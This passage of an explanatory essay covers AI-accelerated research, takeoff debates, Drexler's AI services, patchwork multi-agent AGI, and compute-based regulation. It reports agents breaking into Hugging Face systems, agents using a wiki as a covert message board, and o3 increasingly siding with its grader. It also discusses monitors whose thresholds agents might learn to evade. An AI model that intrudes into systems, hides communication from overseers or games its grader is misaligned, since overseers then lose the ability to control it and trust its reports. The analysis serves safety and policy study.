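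Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling in speed without extra compute refutes the view that a shortage of compute makes additional labour almost useless. The shortage could still become a problem later, and some new methods may work only in larger models. He concludes that the evidence "could go either way". Even if progress did not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

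### Longer tasks and weak judgement

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

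*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may be temporary. For now, these results suggest that AI speeds up the parts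 of research with clear measures of success much more than it speeds up choosing what to measure.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automated AI research is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that METR's figures showed Anthropic had already met it.

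On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy permits this because an expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. Since the statement is partly a forecast, it is weaker evidence of already strong feedback than METR's measurements are, although Anthropic has data that outsiders can't see. Such judgements can also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

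### How the predictions compare with events

| | Yudkowsky | Hanson | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of competence | A few deep insights | Many parts and much accumulated knowledge | General training methods applied to enormous amounts of data |
| Speed of the takeoff | Weeks or hours | Years | Years so far, with signs of acceleration |
| Leading projects | One | Many | Several |
| What arrives first | An AI that improves itself | Computer copies of human brains | Language models trained on human writing |

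Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about architecture. Today's leading models learn law, chemistry and programming through the same training method, rather than being assembled from hand-built parts for each field. Hand-coded knowledge of the kind Hanson admired in Cyc contributes little. General models have also overtaken some specialised ones, including in competitive programming.

Hanson was closer to the truth about knowledge, because a few insights did not remove the need to accumulate it. Training works because people have written down an enormous amount, and a model with the same design but no data would be useless. Developers also spend heavily on data and practice tasks for particular skills. Moonshot, for example, used reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains for a single model. AI systems could take over more of this work.

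Hanson also predicted the number of competitors more accurately. Several companies in the United States and China have strong general models, and they copy one another's methods quickly enough that Anthropic wants to keep its methods secret. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. If developers increasingly keep their best systems for their own research, one of them could build a large lead before outsiders notice.

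Neither man predicted the timing well. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come toward human ability in twenty years, and the typical answer, 5–10% of the way, implied that the rest would take two to four centuries. Yudkowsky's takeoff within weeks has not happened. Gradual progress so far counts against a sudden early jump but not against a later explosion, because the first three doublings take more than two years even in the fastest case in the table of doublings. The important question now is whether the time between doublings keeps shrinking without faster growth in compute.

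An acceleration well short of foom could still leave people too little time to test and correct AI systems. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, the models advance as much during six months of safety testing as they used to in a year.

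## Superintelligence as a collection of specialised services

AI could speed up AI research without any system redesigning itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, built a general account of advanced AI around this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He accepted that automated research could make AI improve explosively, but expected the improvement to be spread over many separate systems, which he called Comprehensive AI Services.

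A summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defines a service as an AI system that produces a limited result for one task within set limits on time and resources. For example, a superhuman translation system might need to know a lot about history and engineering, but it stops once it has translated the text.

Creating a new service is also a task, so a service can do it, either by training a new system or by combining existing ones. Whenever people need a service that doesn't exist, this one can create it. The collection can be broad and adaptable without a common mechanism, because it contains many services and can create more. It can produce agents if customers want them, but it doesn't need an agent to improve.

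Drexler thought such a collection would be safer than a single general agent. A service with a bounded task has little use for resources or survival once the task is over, so most of the argument for instrumental convergence does not apply to it. The collection also doesn't have to behave like one agent, because its services can compete with and criticise one another. People can also read what passes between services, even when they can't see how each one works inside.

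### Dividing up a bridge project

Drexler uses engineering design to show how a large plan can be divided. Suppose a city wants a new bridge.

| Service | What it delivers | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A list of traffic needs and limits on cost | The council compares the list with what residents and engineers asked for |
| Design | Twenty candidate designs | Ordinary physics software calculates whether each can carry the load |
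| Costing | A price range for each design | Auditors test the service on finished bridges whose costs they know |
| Criticism | A list of faults in each design | Engineers plant faults and count how many it finds |
| Construction planning | A schedule and a list of orders | The council approves both before it pays for anything |

No service plans beyond its own step, and the council chooses the design. The checks work best if the services fail in different ways. If 5% of designs have a dangerous fault and the criticism service misses one in ten of those faults, 0.5% of designs pass with one. If that service is a copy of the designer and misses the same faults, the figure could stay near 5%.

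Checking every step does not catch problems that no step covers. The designs and prices could all be correct, but the bridge could still be ruinously expensive to maintain because nobody asked any service about maintenance.

### Whether general agents would do better

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman agent. But he thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

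Many tasks do not divide as neatly as a bridge project. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it. He could not see how separate services for understanding the ideas and writing the essay would share that impression. People also use much the same mental faculties for most tasks. If the services need similar faculties too, it may be more efficient to build one system that has them all and can pick up new tasks without retraining.

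Shah expects services to come first and a general agent to overtake them later. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from data had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate stages. Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3 beat an older model that used a hand-designed strategy at programming, but in protein design, a general model that ran specialised programs did better than another general model that designed the protein shapes itself.

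A collection of services could also turn into an agent. Something has to choose which services to use for a new task, and Ngo argues that an overseer that did this well would need to understand the world broadly and be able to carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Drexler could divide the overseer's job among several services too, but it is again unclear whether the divided version could compete.

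They also disagree about how long people will stay involved. Drexler argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Ngo replies that if a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep one. Drexler's claim is more convincing for rare, large decisions, where waiting a day for a human does little harm. But a company that lets services set its prices, choose its suppliers and screen its job applicants has handed over much of its strategy through many small decisions.

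In the discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked what would stop someone from assembling an agent out of services as soon as this became possible. Drexler expected defenders to have time to prepare, using powerful services, before dangerous agents appeared, but Dai saw no reason to expect such a delay. Dai also pointed out that a planning service might answer a request to cure cancer with a plan that causes human extinction, even though the service stops once it has delivered the plan. Shah thought a dangerous plan would be easier to find and fix than a dangerous goal inside an agent. That helps only if somebody examines the plan, and Dai was imagining a developer who skips this step to save time.

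Building superintelligence as a collection of specialised services would not prevent misuse. Drexler himself lists helping malicious people among the risks, and Shah reads the safety argument as covering only accidents. Dai worried that services that protect people from bad decisions would need wide-ranging reasoning, and so would arrive after narrower services had already created new dangers.

### What language models changed

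Drexler reviewed his proposal in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought the outline still fitted, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general model could translate, summarise and write code. Developers could adapt it to a particular role with instructions or further training. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier.

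The change weakens his case for safety. A general model working as a translator keeps its other abilities, so a bounded job no longer implies a system with limited skills. Drexler acknowledged that a language model can play the part of an agent with almost any goal, and will propose plans for world conquest if someone prompts it the right way. He also granted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a team of agents with separate tasks.

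He found it reassuring that models could learn about the world from text instead of through open-ended practice in it. This is less reassuring now that developers use far more reinforcement learning, because in the experiments on o3, the model's tendency to side with its grader grew during such training.

### General ability from agents that trade

Drexler described services that people develop on purpose. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that becomes generally intelligent without anyone planning it. Its patchwork hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not AGIs individually.

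In the paper's example, Agent A receives a request for a financial report and asks Agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures from the filings, Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results. Together, they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Shared technical standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier for agents to find and use tools and one another's skills. In a market, an agent could also pay another for a skill it lacks.

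Connecting agents can quickly widen the range of tasks they can do. Suppose there are 40 agents, each with a different skill, and a task requires three skills. If the agents could combine perfectly, they would cover 9,880 kinds of task that none of them can do alone, and one more agent with a new skill would add another 780. Real agents combine far less smoothly, but the example shows why Tomašev and colleagues think a better orchestrator, the agent that distributes the work, could cause a sudden jump in ability. They add that a patchwork might not need a central orchestrator, and that it could hire people for narrow jobs while setting the overall aims itself.

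The economic argument for specialised services is that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so customers will choose cheaper specialists that are good enough. This is plausible, but if general models become cheap enough, the saving from using a specialist may not justify the trouble of finding and connecting it.

### Why checking each agent could miss the danger

A test of each of the 40 agents would find 40 skills and none of the 9,880 combinations. Separate tests can also miss harmful behaviour. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon whose prices for a textbook about flies depended on each other. One seller kept its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival kept its price at 1.2706 times the first seller's. Undercutting a competitor slightly is sensible, and so is charging more if customers trust you more. But each round of changes multiplied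 the prices by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, the price of a $100 book passes $23 million after about 52 rounds, and the real price did pass $23 million before it came down. An inspector who examined only one of the rules would have found nothing wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues point to a less visible case, in which pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating with each other. Responsibility is also hard to trace, because an outcome may depend on decisions by many agents with different owners.

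The same mechanism underlies the threat model in which people lose control through many interacting systems. Companies delegate decisions to AI because it is cheaper or faster, and competitors have to follow. The systems then respond mostly to one another. Eventually people can't switch one off without disrupting others that they depend on. A bookseller can correct an absurd price by hand, but a hospital would find it much harder to pause a purchasing system if its staffing and billing systems relied on the results. Losing control in this way requires the collection to cover enough of society's important work, but each system can be narrow.

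The least certain premise is that people would fail to step in while they still could. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Tomašev and colleagues propose similar automatic halts for markets of AI agents. They would also give every agent a verified owner, record its actions, and make it pay a deposit that it loses if it causes harm. Monitoring software would look for groups of agents whose connections are becoming dense and stable. Some of its thresholds would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

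Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that a market of agents is useful only if it affects the outside world, and that every channel to the outside is a possible route for harm. They add that people could not approve millions of actions, and that agents with rigorous safety checks might lose business to cheaper ones. Still, they suggest that a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because much of the important activity happens between agents, where people can record it.

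That advantage disappears if agents communicate in ways nobody is recording. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a 2026 incident in which 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI also admitted that its agents had used a German wiki as a covert message board.

### Teams of general models

By late 2026, AI systems combine features of both proposals, but the parts are less specialised than either Drexler or Tomašev and colleagues described.

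| | Drexler's services | The patchwork hypothesis | Common practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Systems with bounded tasks | Agents with complementary skills | General models with assigned roles, plus specialised tools |
| What connects them | Developers and other services | Orchestrators, markets or direct contact | Often a general model |
| Main source of breadth | The number of services | Delegation and trade | The general models themselves |

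In Anthropic's protein campaigns, for instance, Claude chose specialised programs and used them to carry out a plan, which is much of the job of the overseer that Ngo worried about.

A team of copies of one model is simpler to test, because developers can learn something about every copy by testing one. But the copies share weaknesses, including any unwanted motive that training produced. Even a thorough test of one copy would not show what 700 of them could do together.

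### How EU law defines a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Open Future (2025), a policy organisation, quotes the Act's definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition is based on breadth and does not require the model to have a common mechanism.

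The European Commission's guidelines do not define "significant generality", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Instead, they use a rough test. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22.

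Training compute doesn't measure how many things a model can do, so the guidelines allow a large model to fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and a smaller one to fall within it if it is general enough. Models with one defined task, such as weather modelling, probably fall outside the definition. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and may pose systemic risks. Its provider has further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026, although the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

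Both thresholds apply to individual models. Suppose a company trains 200 specialised language models with 6 × 10^22 operations each. Each model is below the lower threshold, but together they take 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the higher one. If none shows significant generality, none counts as a general-purpose model, however broad the collection is.

Such a collection would still face some regulation, because other parts of the Act cover high-risk AI systems, including specialised ones. Most collections in use today also contain a large language model that the general-purpose rules cover. But those rules place duties on each model's provider, so it is unclear who should test a network that combines models from several companies. A company that adapts a general model into a specialised agent usually does not become a provider, because the adaptation would have to use more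 than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. He would base regulation on these three properties instead of one. By his criteria, AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert. The requirements would become stricter as a system gains more of the properties. A developer would need government approval before training a system with all three, and would be liable for any harm it caused, even without being at fault. Systems that lack one of the three could qualify for ordinary liability.

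Citing Drexler, Aguirre supports building capable systems from limited parts, as long as people keep strict control of the whole. If the whole also acted autonomously, it would have all three properties, and the strictest rules should apply. This approach works when one company assembles the system. In a patchwork, each supplier could argue that its agent is narrow and deserves the lighter rules. Aguirre would let victims hold every responsible party liable, but a court would still have to decide whether the maker of a translation agent is responsible for a network it never saw.

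His limit on compute is harder to avoid by dividing a system into parts, because it counts all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every network involved. If all 200 models in the example contributed to one answer, the total would be at least 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The collection would still be legal, since this is only about 1% of his proposed cap of 10^27. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. This rewards human involvement, but companies could exploit it by adding human edits mainly to reduce the count.

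A better orchestrator could make a network much more capable with almost no extra training compute, so the change might not trigger thresholds based on training compute. Regulators could instead test groups of agents on tasks that no member can do alone, which is close to the monitoring Tomašev and colleagues propose. Regulators would first have to decide which agents belong to the group, and in an open market its membership could change from one task to the next.
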